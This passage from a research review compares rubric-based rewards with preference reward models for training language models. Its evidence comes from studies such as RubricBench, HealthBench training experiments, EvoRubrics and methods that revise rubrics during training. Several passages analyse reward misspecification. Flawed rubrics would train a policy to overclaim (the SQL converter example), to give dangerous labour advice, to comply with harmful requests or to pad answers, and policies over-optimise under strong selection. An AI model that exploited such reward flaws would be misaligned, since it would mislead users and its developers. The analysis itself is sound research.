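Jiang and colleagues also tested the rewards under stronger selection. For each of 100 prompts from WildBench, a collection of real user requests, each reward chose the best of N answers, and a frontier model scored the chosen answer using the benchmark's own rubric. Once N exceeded eight, the answers chosen by Skywork and Rubric-RM got worse, while those chosen by Rubric-ARROW kept improving. Rubric-RM was therefore no better protected against over-optimisation than Skywork, an ordinary preference reward model. Scoring with the benchmark's rubric may have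 helped Rubric-ARROW.

### Rubrics inside preference rewards

Developers can use both rubrics and preferences. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer Inclusion AI, describes how the company trained its Ling 2.0 models, the largest of which has a trillion parameters. For open-ended tasks, the model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model compares every pair of answers. The results determine the rewards. With 16 answers, this would take 120 comparisons.

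A set of criteria called RubriX, covering qualities such as clarity, creativity, emotional resonance and accuracy, guides the reward model's preferences but doesn't produce a separate score. It has a fixed list for each type of task, such as writing, translation, long answers or emotional conversations, rather than a rubric for each prompt. Mathematics and code have separate rewards based on exact checks.

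Inclusion AI credits the tournament with raising consistency scores on open-ended evaluations by 2–10%, but gives no separate figure for RubriX. The report therefore shows that the company found rubrics useful enough to include in training at this scale, but not how much they contributed.

Developers can also combine rubrics with exact checks. Liu and colleagues cite the 2025 paper *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* as an example in reasoning tasks.

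Recent research has moved in the same direction as Ling. *Open Rubric System* argues that scoring answers one at a time makes rewards coarser and easier to game, so it compares answers in pairs using a rubric. *MatrixReward* (October 2026) compared its own method with 13 others on four benchmarks of writing and general requests. Its method, which compares answers on each criterion, averaged 63.0. The best method that compared whole answers averaged 61.8, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO that scored each answer separately against a rubric, averaged 56.1. None of the 13 was a preference reward model. Researchers now seem more interested in which rubric method works best than in whether rubrics beat preference reward models.

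### Where the advantage is supported

The evidence is strongest for instructions with explicit requirements. Every rubric reward in the DPO and GRPO tables beat Skywork on IFEval, by 0.6 to 4.7 points. Programs check the answers on that benchmark, so the scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. The result also makes sense because a rubric can include a word limit or required format taken directly from the prompt, whereas a preference reward model has to detect it.

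For ordinary requests, whether rubric rewards beat preference reward models depends on how the rubric method is designed. RLCF lost to Skywork, a preference reward model, Rubric-RM roughly tied with it, and Rubric-ARROW beat it on length-corrected scores. A newer preference reward model could change this ranking.

In medicine, the only comparison with a preference reward model is small. Liu and colleagues trained policies with DPO and tested them on HealthBench, where the untrained model scored 21.6. Training with ArmoRM, a preference reward model, raised the score to 22.5, compared with 22.7 for RM-R1 and 23.8 for Rubric-RM. Rubric-RM's advantage over ArmoRM is therefore 1.3 points, on a benchmark that itself grades by rubric. Preference reward models also ranked the answers used to train Rubric-RM on medicine, so the result doesn't show that rubrics work without such models.

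Rubric rewards remain largely untested against preference reward models on creative writing. Xu and colleagues report a score of 39.3 on a creative writing benchmark after several rounds of DPO with Rubric-ARM, but the main competitor they mention, at 38.8, was also trained with a rubric reward, using the method from *Rubrics as Rewards*.

The evidence on safety favours preference reward models. Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW scored more than 25 points below ArmoRM on RewardBench's safety questions, and RLCF's checklists also did badly there. Training on general chat data may explain part of these low scores, since Chen, Zhao and colleagues brought their rubric model to within three points of ArmoRM. None of these studies tested whether lower scores lead to less safe policies.

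The studies of rubric training in science, law, finance and tool-using agents compared rubrics with holistic judges, other rubrics or the untrained model. None trained the same policy with a strong preference reward model.

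## Do expert rubrics train better models than model-written ones?

Two prominent results seem to disagree on whether people or models should write the rubrics. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricBench* that graders pick the better of two answers far more often with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. But Gunjal and colleagues found that policies trained on physicians' rubrics did about as well as policies trained on model-written ones.

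The two results are compatible. RubricBench consists of unusually difficult pairs, and its models had to write their rubrics from the prompt alone. In the training experiment, the best model-written rubrics drew on answers written by physicians.

### Human rubrics on misleading pairs

RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets, in which people had already marked one answer as better. The team, which includes researchers at Tencent, kept only pairs that were hard to judge for at least one of three reasons: the prompt made several demands, some unstated; the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident; or the final answers alone didn't show which was better, so a judge had to follow the reasoning.

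Nine annotators, a mix of practitioners and doctoral students in computer science and related fields, wrote the human rubrics. Two of them worked independently on each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept only what they agreed on. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes/no criteria.

The table shows how often various graders picked the better answer, in per cent. Guessing would give 50.

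| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubrics | Human rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

The same grader was 22 to 28 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with rubrics it wrote itself. The gap is about as large for GPT-5.1 as for GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model.

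Using more computation to write rubrics didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 32 rubrics per prompt instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and two rounds of refinement changed Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by less than a point. With just two randomly chosen human criteria, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%. Later methods haven't done much better than the model-written rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues tested their own method, Rubricon, on the benchmark in October 2026 and got 59.8%, even though they counted only pairs whose scores clearly differed.

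Zhang and colleagues also had two people judge 100 of the pairs. The judges were right 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% with Gemini's. So the problem is mostly in the rubrics, since even human judges did badly with the model-written ones.

### What the models left out

To find out what was wrong with the generated rubrics, Zhang and colleagues compared them with the human ones criterion by criterion:

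rubric recall = human criteria that match at least one generated criterion / all human criteria

unmatched share = generated criteria that match no human criterion / all generated criteria

Two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. Across five ways of generating rubrics, 26% to 54% of the expert criteria had a match among the generated ones (recall), and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no expert criterion. CheckEval, the method with the highest recall, starts from broad criteria chosen by people.

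Zhang and colleagues call the share of model-written criteria that match no human criterion the "hallucination rate", which overstates the problem. The Auto-Rubric method writes 13.2 criteria on average, while a typical human rubric has about five. Even if Auto-Rubric's criteria covered all five without repetition, 62% of them would be unmatched. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was, it gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones. Most of the extra criteria were therefore probably reasonable, and the human criteria that models left out did more harm.

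In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database that doesn't use SQL, and wants it "to handle all the cases". No short program can do that. The human-written rubric has three criteria: the answer should acknowledge that covering every case is unrealistic, define which queries it supports, and provide code for those. The model-written rubric requires the code to handle all the cases, and to use a specific parsing library and programming pattern that the user never mentioned.

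Answer A presents a partial converter as a complete one. Answer B says full conversion isn't feasible and proposes a more limited version. B wins under the human rubric because it is honest about its limits, but under the model-written rubric it loses points for being incomplete while A passes. If both answers came from the same policy during GRPO training with that rubric, the update would make A's false claim more likely and B's honest answer less likely. Any competent grader could check whether an answer admits its limits, but the model-written rubric doesn't include that criterion.

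The example may be less clear-cut than it looks. Zhang and colleagues separately list mistakes that graders make with human rubrics, and one is choosing answer B for the same prompt. They count this as a mistake because B's conversion logic consisted only of comments. They may be describing a different pair of answers.

In a similar example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires asking for the rate, while the model's rubric checks the arithmetic for whatever rate the answer assumes. The problem is worst for safety. With one method of writing rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash picked the better answer on 25.3% of the safety pairs using its own rubrics and 91.3% using human ones. A rubric that lists everything a harmful request asks for will favour the answer that complies. There are only about 80 safety pairs, but a result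 so far below 50% is unlikely to be due to chance.

None of these criteria required specialist knowledge of the kind a physician uses to choose the right dose. The annotators recognised that a request was impossible, ambiguous or harmful.

### How the selection lowers the scores

Preference reward models scored no better than guessing on RubricBench, with ArmoRM at 50.3%, InternLM2-Reward at 47.3% and Tulu 3 at 47.1%. ArmoRM scores about 90% on RewardBench, so much of the difference must come from which response pairs each benchmark includes.

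For example, the RM-Bench results described earlier imply that the 8B Skywork model would be about 68% accurate on an even mix of easy and hard pairs. Without the easy pairs, in which the right answer is also the more polished one, the same model's accuracy would fall to 46.6%. Many of the RubricBench pairs passed a filter that removes easy pairs like these.

Selecting difficult pairs probably also widens the gap between human and model-written rubrics. A grader with a vague rubric has to rely on its own judgment, which would often be right on ordinary pairs but is unreliable on these. The gap of 22 to 28 points therefore measures how much human rubrics help on difficult pairs, not on a typical training prompt.

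### Training on physicians' rubrics

In the HealthBench experiment described earlier, Gunjal and colleagues compared training with physicians' rubrics to training with model-written ones. The table adds the exact score for physicians' rubrics and the result of training a model to imitate the reference answers.

| Training | Score on held-out HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|
| Imitating reference answers, no reward | 20.4% |
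| Holistic judge | 23.9% |
| Judge with the reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with the reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics had an advantage in this comparison because the test also used physicians' rubrics. Even so, the policy trained on them scored 1.1 points lower than the one trained on the best model-written rubrics. That gap is probably within the noise. Gunjal and colleagues give no error bars, and they report scores of 35.9% and 37.2% in different tables for what looks like the same setup.

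The model-written rubrics may have done so well because of the reference answers. Adding these answers raised the score from 32.0% to 35.9%, so some of the experts' knowledge may have reached the policy through the answers instead of through criteria. Imitating the answers directly gave the worst result in the table. In a later study, physicians' answers to HealthBench prompts earned an average of only 37% of the available points on the physicians' rubrics. But an answer that earns few points can still contain the facts a model needs to write good criteria.

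Without reference answers, the results agree with RubricBench's, though the differences are much smaller. The physicians' rubrics beat o3-mini's by 2.8 points. Gunjal and colleagues also tried rubrics that other models wrote without reference answers. These gave scores from 31.1% (a 32B Qwen model) to 34.2% (GPT-4o), the highest of which is within a point of the score from the physicians' rubrics.

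Some rubric design choices mattered as much as who wrote the rubrics. In that other table, keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%.

Scale AI sells expert-written data, so it had no obvious interest in finding that physicians' rubrics gave no advantage. But the paper also concludes that expert guidance is "crucial" for generating rubrics, which better serves the company's interests.

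### Similar rubrics can give different scores

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tested whether a model's rubrics can be judged by how closely they resemble an expert's. They had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for HealthBench prompts in several ways. Their proposed method first shows the model the physicians' rubrics for the 20 most similar prompts in a training set.

Under the stricter of two similarity thresholds, 56% of the physicians' criteria had no match in the rubrics the model wrote from the prompt alone, and 56% of the model's criteria had no match in the physicians' rubrics. With the retrieved examples, both figures fell to between 41% and 42%, but the examples also made the rubrics more repetitive.

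Dhole and Agichtein then scored physicians' answers with both kinds of rubric. The rank correlation between the scores was 0.43 when the model wrote rubrics from the prompt alone and up to 0.55 when it also had retrieved examples. They also used GRPO to train the model to write rubrics, basing much of the reward on similarity to the physicians' rubrics. This training made the rubrics more similar by all five of the study's measures but worse at scoring answers, with the correlation falling to 0.33.

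A published example shows how a rubric can look sensible and still fail. A woman in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. The model's rubric, written from the prompt alone, has five criteria with positive weights, which add up to 17, and five with negative weights, which add up to −17. The negative ones should describe faults, but the model phrased all five as virtues. For example, an answer loses 5 points if it "avoids suggesting any home management of complications". With the usual formula, a perfect answer would score

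(17 − 17) / 17 = 0

An answer that earned the same 17 points but also gave the dangerous advice would score 1. Training on this rubric would encourage the policy to give that advice. A reader comparing the two lists might miss the mistake because the criteria cover the right topics. Mistakes like this could explain why rubrics written from the prompt alone gave the physicians' answers a negative average score (−0.035). Only one of the five negative criteria in the rubric written with retrieved examples has the same flaw.

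The physicians' rubric for this prompt also has problems. It awards 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in a prolonged labour, but deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

### From picking answers to training a policy

Model-written rubrics vary a great deal in how well they help a judge pick the better answer, which is a more useful test than their resemblance to human-written rubrics. *C2* (2026) compared good and poor model-written rubrics on 300 pairs of answers that had both kinds. Without a rubric, a judge based on Qwen3 was right 61.0% of the time. Good rubrics raised this to 74.7%, and poor ones lowered it to 49.3%. This 25-point gap is about as large as the one between human and model-written rubrics on RubricBench, although the two benchmarks use different pairs.

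A rubric that often picks the worse of two answers can still be useful in training, because training combines many judgements. Suppose each pair of answers moves the policy one step towards the one the rubric favours. If the rubric is right on 60 of 100 pairs, the policy takes 60 steps in the right direction and 40 in the wrong one, a net gain of 20. If the rubric is right on 85, the net gain is 70. The policy improves with either rubric, but more slowly with the weaker one.

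This holds only if the mistakes are unrelated. If the rubrics regularly favour answers that claim too much, as in the SQL example, the mistakes all push in the same direction and the policy learns to overclaim. This habit might hardly affect an average HealthBench score, because it would matter on only some prompts. Model-written rubrics could therefore match physicians' rubrics on average and still teach a policy to handle impossible or ambiguous requests badly. RubricBench suggests this is a real risk, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train any policies.

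### Newer training experiments

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the main newer comparison that includes expert rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on 4,000 HealthBench prompts, using either the physicians' fixed rubrics or rubrics that another copy of the model wrote during training. At each step, this copy writes several rubrics per prompt, and the model being trained receives its average score across them as its reward.

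The rubric writer is trained at the same time. Its reward has four parts, which favor rubrics that spread out the scores of the policy's answers, cover different topics, resemble the physicians' rubric, and help the policy revise its answers to score higher on the physicians' rubric. The last two parts depend on the physicians' work. In a second version, Ding and colleagues removed the physicians' rubrics from the reward.

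The table shows results for the 4B model. RaR-Medicine uses model-written rubrics from the dataset by Gunjal and colleagues. MT-Bench scores general chat from 1 to 10, and the other columns are percentages.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1 (starting point for the rows below) | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
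| Physicians' rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics without physicians' rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |
| EvoRubrics with physicians' rubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |

Training directly on the physicians' rubrics gave the smallest gain on HealthBench-Hard, even though that test uses physicians' rubrics. It also made the model worse on the other three tests. The version of EvoRubrics without expert input did much better on HealthBench-Hard but had similar losses on the other tests. The best version used the physicians' rubrics to guide the rubric writer rather than to score the policy. With the 8B model, its lead on HealthBench-Hard over training directly on the physicians' rubrics was smaller (42.3 to 38.3).

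These runs differ in more than who wrote the rubrics. The policy trained on physicians' rubrics got its reward from one fixed rubric per prompt, while the EvoRubrics policies got a reward averaged over several changing rubrics, which should be less noisy. In another run, Ding and colleagues stopped the rubric writer from learning, and the policy still did better on all four tests than the one trained on physicians' rubrics. They suggest that rubrics from the same base model suit the policy better, but averaging over several rubrics could also explain the result. They also ran each experiment only once and used the same grader, DeepSeek-V3.2, for training and testing.

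Other recent experiments compare only model-written rubrics with one another. *RubricArmor* (2026) used GRPO to train three small models on 2,000 WildChat prompts with rubrics from several methods. Its own rubrics gave the best length-corrected results on AlpacaEval. With them, Qwen2.5-3B's win rate was 6.6% higher in relative terms than with rubrics from the best competing method, Chasing the Tail.

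*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for long-form writing. In its method, a model proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for a request, merges them into five to eight, and then describes what each level of quality looks like. A 4B model trained with these rubrics scored 0.097 higher on WritingBench, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one trained with rubrics that a model wrote in a single step. This is a large difference, but the writing model also sees a rubric alongside each request, both in training and in the test, so a better rubric helps it directly as well as through the reward.

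These studies show that the way a model writes rubrics affects the trained policy, but not how an expert's rubrics would have done. Mehta and colleagues trained only on expert rubrics, so their results don't compare the two either. The direct evidence comes from two sets of experiments on HealthBench, both with Qwen models of at most 8 billion parameters. Neither found that physicians' rubrics trained a better policy than the best model-written ones, but in both, the best model-written rubrics made use of the physicians' work. The question remains open in law and finance, where experts argue most strongly that their judgement is needed.

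### What expert rubrics cost

Expert rubrics require many people. The table compares four datasets. The number of physicians for HealthBench comes from the survey by Chen and colleagues.

| Dataset | Experts | Prompts | Prompts per expert | Criteria per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 | 5,000 | 19 | about 10 |
| PRBench | 182 | 1,100 | 6 | 10–30 |
| ProfBench | 38 | 80 | 2 | 15–59 |
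| RubricBench | 9 | 1,147 | 127 | 2–10 |

The range is wide because a short rubric for an everyday request takes far less work than one for a consulting project. ProfBench required 10 to 20 hours per task, so a training set of 1,000 such tasks would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours. At an illustrative expert wage of $100 an hour, that would cost $1 million to $2 million.

Model-written rubrics are several orders of magnitude cheaper than expert-written ones. The checklists in *CM2* cost about $0.10 each. More careful methods are still cheap, though they use more computation. Rubricon, for example, needs roughly 2,500 verdicts per prompt to choose among its drafts.

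*Autorubric* (2026), which describes software for grading with rubrics, gives figures for estimating the price of a verdict. In one experiment, a 4B model trained for 50 steps on about 320 prompts from AdvancedIF, with eight answers per prompt at each step and an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria per prompt. Grading required about 95,000 verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash and cost about $12 in total. At that price, Rubricon's 2,500 verdicts would cost about 30 cents. Grading is therefore a minor expense with either kind of rubric, at least for small models and short answers, and nearly all of the difference in cost comes from writing the rubrics.

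Experts can save time by editing a model's draft of a rubric, as Tkachenko and colleagues recommend. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 method in which a model drafts each rubric, experts refine it once, and model graders apply it at scale. People agreed with one another more often when they used the same rubric.

*RUBAS* (2026), a study of training safer agents, compared human-revised rubrics with rubrics written by three models on 200 training examples. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, which suggests that people mostly tightened criteria that were too lenient or too vague. Scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics were the closest to those from the revised ones, differing by 0.115 on average. When GPT-5.1 wrote five rubrics for the same example, their scores varied by a similar amount (0.120). For this model, human revision therefore changed the scores about as much as asking for another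 draft would have. A few of the revisions might still have corrected serious mistakes.

Editors can spot a bad criterion more easily than a missing one. An expert who carefully reads the rubric for the woman in labour should notice that it deducts points for good advice. But missing criteria were the main problem on RubricBench, so an editor might do better to list what a good answer needs before reading the draft. Where experts have already answered the question, as in HealthBench, a model can use their answer to write the rubric, and the experts can spend their time checking it.

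Whether a rubric is worth its cost also depends on how long it stays useful. A developer can use the same rubric to train several models, so even an expensive one may pay for itself. But a fixed rubric provides less signal as the model learns to meet its criteria, and a criterion that specifies a fact, such as a drug dose, has to change when professional guidance does. Tkachenko and colleagues argue that rubrics must work on answers from stronger future models to justify the experts' effort. They therefore tested rubrics written by GPT-5.1 on answers from newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they say it's unclear whether the rubrics will still distinguish good answers from better ones as models improve.

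## Can rubrics and graders keep up with the model in training?

Developers usually write a rubric before training starts, but the model's answers change during training. A fixed rubric can then fail in two ways.

One is saturation: a criterion that every answer meets has no effect on training with GRPO.

The other is that answers develop faults that no criterion mentions. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer says this and adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Another also says it, but adds an irrelevant remark about how the white solid dissolves in acid. Both get full marks, so nothing discourages the policy from padding its answers with such remarks.

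Revising the rubric during training can address both problems. It doesn't fix grader error, for which a stronger grader is the more direct remedy.

### Comparing answers during training

Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI start with a human-written rubric and add criteria at every training step. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current policy and one from a control model. The control is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step. o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns the useful ones into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. GPT-4.1-mini then grades the answers on the old and new criteria together.

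A mathematical argument supports adding criteria. Suppose that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric leaves out. Then

error in the policy's update ≤ S × total weight of the missing criteria

where S measures how strongly the probabilities of the policy's answers respond to changes in its parameters. Halving the missing weight halves this limit. But the argument assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there and that the grader applies it correctly. A new criterion that has nothing to do with quality would add an error that the formula doesn't count.

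The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts and, in separate runs, on 1,864 expert-written problems in science and mathematics. The GPQA-Diamond scores in the table come from the expert runs, and the other scores come from the everyday ones. To measure win rates, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in training, judge responses to held-out prompts.

| Reward | Held-out prompts, win rate | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
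|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Rubrics by o3-mini | 52.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 |
| Human-written rubrics | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human-written, plus fixed universal requirements | 59.1 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from comparisons with the initial model | 67.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

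Adding new criteria at every step raised the AlpacaEval win rate by up to 8.6 points over fixed human-written rubrics, but by only 2.4 to 3.5 points after correcting for length. Adding the same universal requirements to every rubric did nearly as well, with a length-corrected gain of 2.3 points. Viswanathan and colleagues had written these requirements for RLCF. The new criteria did better than the universal requirements on Arena-Hard. On GPQA-Diamond, the best version gained 1.9 points over the fixed rubrics, or about four of the 198 questions.

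In these runs, human-written rubrics beat the ones o3-mini wrote from the prompt alone on seven of the study's nine measures, which fits the RubricBench results. However, Scale stands to benefit from this finding, and the comparison didn't include model-written rubrics based on reference answers, the kind that did best in the HealthBench experiments.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues, some of whom work at Alibaba, later compared the same method with fixed rubrics for training three other small models. Averaged over seven benchmarks in medicine, science and psychology, the gains over fixed rubrics were 0.1, 1.4 and 1.3 points.

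### Adding information from searches

Comparing two answers shows where they differ, but not which one is right. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave the rubric writer outside information in *DR Tulu*, where they trained an agent that searches the web and writes long research reports.

Before training, the system searches the web for each question and gives the results to GPT-4.1, which writes a permanent rubric. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's reports on the question and everything the policy found in its searches. It then writes new criteria that reward useful new information or penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word, which makes citations look more precise. The system discards new criteria on which all the reports score the same and keeps a limited number of the rest, choosing those with the widest spread of scores.

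Reinforcement learning raised the 8B model's average on four benchmarks from 54.5 to 65.6. (The study reports a starting average of 53.9, but its four scores average 54.5.) The evolving criteria account for only a small part of this gain. In a separate comparison, training with the permanent rubrics alone gave scores up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued. All four benchmarks also grade by rubric, although people wrote or checked those rubrics.

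In another experiment, Shao and colleagues trained for 500 steps on different kinds of fixed rubrics. Rubrics based on search results gave an average score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote without searching and 54.7 before training. Searching helped most on HealthBench, where the policy scored 37.5 before training, 37.9 after training on the search-based rubrics, and 34.8 after training on the rubrics written without searching. The searches therefore mainly prevented a loss on that benchmark. Nearly all the improvement over the starting model came from a benchmark of questions about scientific literature that also scores citations.

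### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A revised rubric could also measure the wrong differences between answers. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues, several of them at Scale AI, argue that mistakes in ranking the best answers harm training most.

Their theoretical result concerns a policy that maximises its reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Let an answer's true quality be its percentile among the starting model's answers, from 0 to 1. Assume that the reward uses the same scale but may put answers in the wrong order. The chance that an answer from the trained policy beats one from the starting model is then

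win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

where q(u) is the true quality of an answer to which the reward assigns percentile u. The exponential gives most of the weight to answers with high rewards. With β at 0.1, an answer at the top counts about 148 times as much as one in the middle.

For that value of β, a perfect reward gives a win rate of 90%. A reward that reverses the order of the worse half of the answers still gives 90%, but one that reverses the better half gives only 60%. In all three cases, the policy moves equally far from the starting model, so the penalty doesn't reveal the mistake.

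The result relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the reward has no ties, though real rubrics often give good answers the same score. It also assumes that the reward depends only on an answer's true quality, so the reward can't favour the longer of two equally good answers. The theory therefore explains why scoring errors at the top of the range matter, but doesn't cover some of the errors that policies exploit most.

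To apply the idea, GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt. A procedure then repeats the following steps before training starts:

1. Score a pool of answers from strong models with the current rubric.
2. Take the two highest-scoring answers.
3. Have GPT-4.1 find what distinguishes them and revise the rubric accordingly.

In a medical example, two strong answers had the same score until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer mentioned the imaging.

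The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each kind of rubric. In the table, a "good" pair comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a "great" pair from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last row uses a pool of 16 answers from several leading models. To get the win rates, GPT-4.1 compared each trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a version of the same model that had already been trained to follow instructions.

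| Training | General prompts, win rate | Medicine, win rate | HealthBench | Finance, win rate | PRBench finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 10.8 | 17.2 | 5.8 | 17.4 |
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.9 | 25.8 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 22.2 |
| Initial rubric | 31.3 | 21.7 | 30.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 26.9 |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 28.4 |
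| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 35.1 | 49.6 | 30.2 |

Refining the rubrics with better and more varied answers improved results on every measure. The win rates are weaker evidence than they look because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the same model for both so that differences between the writer's and judge's preferences wouldn't affect the results. The gains on HealthBench and PRBench are more convincing because experts wrote the criteria.

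In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse. The refined rubrics delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. On pairs of strong answers, even the best version of the refined rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference less than half the time, counting ties as errors, compared with 40.3% for the initial rubrics.

### Replacing criteria that have stopped working

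Two methods from October 2026 change a rubric only where the policy's scores show a problem. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write video scripts. The policy writes eight scripts for each request, and Qwen3.7-Plus grades them. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, it becomes eligible for replacement. GPT-5.4 compares the scripts and writes up to three replacement criteria, and Qwen3.7-Plus scores the same scripts again before the policy is updated. All other criteria stay the same.

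In one case, all eight scripts contained everything the user had asked for in a ghost story. The replacement criterion required the ending to explain the earlier clues. One script revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained, so it now scored zero. Another kept full marks because its ending explained the clues.

On a fixed set of 12 quality measures, these policies averaged 75.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for policies trained with fixed rubrics written for each request and 63.7 before training. The scores for trained policies are averages of four runs. Replacement criteria worked best when they penalised a flaw in the scripts. When they rewarded a desirable quality instead, the gain over fixed rubrics was about half as large. This fits the finding by Mahmoud and colleagues that rubrics put too little weight on the absence of faults.

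GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacements and did this scoring, so it could have favoured scripts that reflected its own preferences. But Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred the new policy's scripts, and so did people. Five computer science doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which policy had produced each one. The majority preferred the script from the policy with revised rubrics in 38 pairs and the one from the policy with fixed rubrics in 13. This is unusually direct evidence for revising rubrics, though the raters weren't professional scriptwriters.

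Tian and colleagues also adapted the DR Tulu method to the same task, where it scored 70.4, lower than fixed rubrics. One possible reason is that the rubric writer had no search results to learn from in script writing.

Replacing saturated criteria risks removing a safeguard that the policy needs later, as Rubricon's pruning does. The script policies mostly continued to meet the earlier requirements, but that is less reassuring for medicine, where even a rare lapse could matter.

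Zhang, Xu and colleagues avoid this by rewriting a criterion while keeping its purpose and weight. In their method, CoCA, the policy writes four answers normally and four with the rubric in its prompt. If all eight answers meet a criterion, DeepSeek-V3.2 makes it stricter. If none do, it makes the criterion easier so that partial progress earns credit. If the only answers that meet the criterion are ones written with the rubric, the policy can already meet it but doesn't do so unprompted. Training then uses a suitable one of those answers to teach the policy to meet the criterion without seeing the rubric.

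Easier criteria could cause problems where partial progress isn't good enough. If no answer recommended 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate, a relaxed criterion might accept any dose below 780 mEq. That would push the policy toward lower doses, but it would also reward a dose of 600 mEq.

Across the same seven benchmarks, CoCA's average was 2.4 to 3.1 points higher than with fixed rubrics, depending on the policy. DeepSeek-V3.2 also did the grading in training, so the researchers repeated the medical tests for the 8B policy with three other judges:

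| Judge | Before training | Fixed rubrics | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 47.0 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 32.8 | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| GLM-5 | 36.0 | 45.7 | 49.7 |

The advantage over fixed rubrics is as large under these judges as under the training grader, so it probably doesn't come from exploiting DeepSeek's errors.

It's less clear how much the revised criteria contributed. When the researchers used only CoCA's rubric changes, the HealthBench score rose from 41.9 to 46.3, close to the full method's 46.9. But on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark, the score fell from 49.9 to 48.7, while the full method reached 52.8.

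### Rubrics written by the policy itself

In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues at Peking University and Baidu present a method called RACE. The policy, a Qwen3-8B model, alternates between answering prompts and writing rubrics, while a much smaller Qwen3-1.7B grades the answers.

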